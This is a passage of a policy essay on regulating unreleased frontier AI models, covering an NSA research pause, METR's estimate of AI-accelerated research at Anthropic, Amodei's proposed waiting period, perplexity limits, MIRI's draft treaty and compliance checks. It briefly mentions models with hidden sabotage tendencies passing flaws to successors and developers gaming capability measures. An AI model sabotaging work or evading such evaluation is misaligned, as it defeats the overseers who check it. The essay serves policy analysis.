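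The NSA therefore asked the companies, which had reasons besides patriotism to agree. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. A company that expects to need approval for its next model will hesitate to refuse a request. VandeHei calls this "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how it handled encryption.

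An informal request is quick, and it avoids the First Amendment challenge that a mandatory licence for research would invite. But it has no published standard, companies have no right to appeal, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats companies equally. When the government openly tried to control encryption software in the 1990s, people could at least challenge it in court.

A norm on use would be hard to write for this case because cryptographers test a system by trying to break it, so defenders and attackers do the same work until they decide what to do with the result. A law could more easily regulate that decision. It could, for example, require a developer to report a serious weakness to a named agency within days and keep the method confidential for a fixed period, and it could let a court review any longer delay. The government would not have to approve the research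 beforehand.

### Models for selected customers

Governments and companies have had more practice with models that are good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* described the model as still withheld from the public two months after its unveiling. Then in June, the government limited who could use Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

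The restriction on Mythos Preview kept the ability rare for about four months, until Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. That period matters more than how long the company withheld the model.

Giving partners access before release worked fairly well for software because each could repair its own programs during the delay. With encryption, a bank's computer has to use the same system as its customers' phones, so neither can switch alone. A four-month head start would let a few companies prepare but leave most of the internet unchanged.

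A restricted release also doesn't limit the developer's own use of the model. While only a few partners could use Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff could use it as much as the company allowed, including to write code for its successor.

### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

AI models wrote about 80% of Anthropic's code by mid-2026, and its typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. This does not necessarily make research eight times as fast, because someone still has to think of the experiments, and running them takes computing power.

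METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to measure the effect on progress. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

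In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's ability index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

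The result depended a good deal on the method. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR said the number might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do.

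METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If 80% is right and the contributions simply add up, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without AI would still have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Tests with clear answers leave out a lot of research, including the choice of what to study, and progress in those areas may be slower. The METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress is also becoming harder to measure. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Even with the cautious estimate of a 1.4-fold speedup, a safety team trying to keep up with the models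 would have about eight and a half months to do what used to take it a year.

### What the public could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact private information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe, within limits, what it had left out. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

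Anthropic's reason for redacting has some merit. A detailed account of how AI speeds up research would show competitors how to do it, so full disclosure could spread the danger the evaluation was meant to measure. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping the account secret, and readers cannot tell which motive led to a given redaction.

In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

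In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

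A law could use a similar trigger, such as a duty that begins when AI doubles the pace of research. METR's experience suggests that this would be a poor legal test, because reasonable methods gave estimates both above and below a doubling, and the company held nearly all the data. Requiring companies to admit evaluators and report the estimate would work better than a penalty that depended on its exact value.

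### Amodei's waiting period

In June, Dario Amodei wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that failed safety tests, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By September he had gone further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up.

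Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turned this into an outline for legislation. It proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and some control over the pace of the frontier. Amodei still considers a general pause in development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

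The speed limit would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This rule restricts internal use, so the company could still finish training the model and study it during the wait. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. It also limited development by delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

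The wait would probably slow research less than its name suggests, because a company can keep using its old model in the meantime. Suppose it produces a new model every 180 days. Research goes 1.5 times as fast with the old model as with human work alone, and twice as fast with the new one. Without a wait, the company does 360 days' worth of human research in those 180 days. With a 90-day wait it does 315, an eighth less. A 14-day wait reduces the total by only 2%.

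The main benefit would be giving evaluators two or three months to look for hidden flaws in a new model, such as a tendency to sabotage certain work, before it wrote code for its successor. A model that helps to design its successor's training could pass such flaws on.

Lawmakers would have to define "much stronger" and decide what counts as help. Writing training code clearly does, but fixing the office email or summarising research papers might not. They would also have to decide whether the rule covers customers. If a company could sell a new model during the wait, a competitor could rent it and immediately use it to build AI. The rule would then slow only the company that made the model, unless it also delayed the model's release or applied to other frontier developers.

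Amodei's other proposal, government power to block risky training, limits development directly. Officials would have to decide before they could test the finished model. They could examine the developer's safety plan, results from smaller versions, and copies of the model saved during training. This evidence is weaker than a test of the final model, but officials would have it while they could still stop the model from being built.

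### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the Trump adviser, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Karpf (2026), who is more favourable to regulation than Sacks, had raised a related worry two months earlier in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agreed that commercial competition was dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and asked why the industry should police itself.

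Investors did not seem to think the voluntary limits would hurt Anthropic, whose shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced them. Some researchers have suspected the company of exaggerating. In *Scientific American*, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology complained that the big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train" about self-improving AI. METR's later estimate weakens that complaint, though METR had to rely on Anthropic's data.

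Whether the waiting period would favour Anthropic depends mostly on how the law defined a stronger model. If it meant stronger than any existing model, the leader would have to wait while others caught up. If the law instead compared each model with the same company's last one, a follower that made a large jump would also have to wait, even if Anthropic already had something better. This would protect the leader and give Sacks a good argument. Regulators could also choose and pay the evaluators themselves. The charge is a reason to write the law carefully and keep the companies that benefit from controlling it, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary.

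### Altman and Brockman's limits

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring this by perplexity, according to The Next Web.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each token that might come next. A tester takes a text of N tokens and records the probability, p, that the model gave to each token that actually appeared. The perplexity is then:

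(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had guessed among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Different models divide text into tokens differently, so to compare them fairly, we have to convert the result into a figure per character.

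A limit on perplexity would be a rule on development, since a developer can calculate perplexity during training and stop when the model reaches the limit. The measurement takes little compute, and no one has to judge an essay or a piece of research. It also reflects all of pretraining, whereas a virology test does not measure a model's skill at hacking.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity doesn't measure much of what makes models capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as code that passes its tests. This can make a model far better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan expects that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards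 more reinforcement learning. The limit would then have the same flaw as California's SB 1047, whose count of training computation missed small reasoning models.

He also thinks the measure is easy to game. A company would want its model to look worse at prediction than it was, and could do this by slightly adjusting the probabilities that the model reports. An evaluator would therefore need access to the original model and its training records, and would need to test the model on text that the developer had never seen.

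Human performance is also not a useful baseline. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next token better than people did. By that standard, AI passed human ability years ago, when it still could not do most people's jobs. The companies would have to choose a limit by studying what models at each level can do, and those studies would contain most of the information that mattered.

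Perplexity could still be useful as one warning sign among several, especially for catching an unexpectedly large gain from pretraining. Relying on an agreement between companies is a harder problem, because nobody could compel a company to join, and competition law may restrict rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. A government would probably have to authorise and enforce the limits.

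### The treaty drafted by MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligent AI for more than two decades, wants to halt dangerous development. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Under the treaty, people could keep using safe existing AI, but members would stop making models more capable until they knew how to do so safely.

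The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need monitoring. Members would also move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into facilities open to inspection.

A laboratory that stayed below the limit on chips could not easily secretly exceed the limit on training. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically achieves around 40% of that, so a group of 16 would need about five years to reach the ban at 10^24 operations. The same group could reach 10^22 in less than three weeks, however, and better methods would let the laboratory do more with each operation.

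For this reason the draft also prohibits research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. This part would be much harder to enforce, because inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but developing a better training algorithm may need only a few researchers and a modest computer. In the United States, a ban on publishing such work would also face the constitutional objections to research secrecy.

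The treaty deals most directly with the dangers of unreleased models, since it would stop companies from building the most capable ones, but it would also require the most from governments. Scher and his colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist. Major powers have shown little willingness to accept verified limits on a valuable technology that has no substitute, and in Geneva the United States and Russia would not agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Stronger evidence of danger could change that, but if governments wait for a disaster, the treaty may come too late to prevent it.

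### How to check compliance

The proposals restrict different activities, so inspectors would need different kinds of evidence.

| Proposal | What it limits | How outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA's requested pause | Internal use, for research on cryptography | Access records and reports from staff |
| Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days | Internal use, for building the next model | Logs of which model did which work |
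| Amodei's power to block training | Development | Notice of large runs and records of computing |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Development | Tests of the original model on secret text |
| MIRI's treaty | Development, including some research | Chip tracking, data centre inspections and interviews |

Rules on internal use have a practical advantage because a frontier model runs on servers that its developer controls. The company can record every request and link it to an employee or an automated agent. An evaluator could then compare those records with the computing power in use to look for unrecorded requests. Nobody outside the company could see any of this, so the waiting period would depend on Amodei's other proposal, to give evaluators access similar to that of employees.

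Those evaluators would also need the right to report a breach without the company's consent. METR's agreement let Anthropic remove evidence from a public report, which is tolerable for a voluntary study but would seriously weaken enforcement. A law could let the company keep trade secrets from the public while giving the full record to a regulator, as the FRONTIER Act would do for its verifiers.

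### The five questions for unreleased models

A company's internal use of a model is very hard to see from outside. The public learned of the reported pause in cryptography research only through the news, and a company ignoring the request would have been just as hard to notice. A large training run is easier to detect because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity.

Only a handful of companies have models strong enough for these rules to matter, so placing evaluators inside each one is practical, at least within one country. The United States could not use its own laws to place evaluators inside the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot, so keeping a waiting period in place for the long term would eventually require an agreement with China.

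A company could gain a great deal by breaking such a rule. If a stronger model speeds up research, each week of early use brings the next model closer, and that model may speed up research further. The temptation grows as models improve, whereas an extra nuclear warhead became less useful once a country had enough.

Harm can occur before a model is released. The announcement about encryption caused a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, even though nobody had attacked anything. Someone who stole the method from a company's files would be more dangerous and would not need the model.

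A company can stop using a model within minutes, but it cannot easily remove that model's contribution from a successor it has already trained. A mathematical discovery is even harder to take back, because a few people can remember it. New encryption will protect messages sent after the change, but not those already intercepted and stored.
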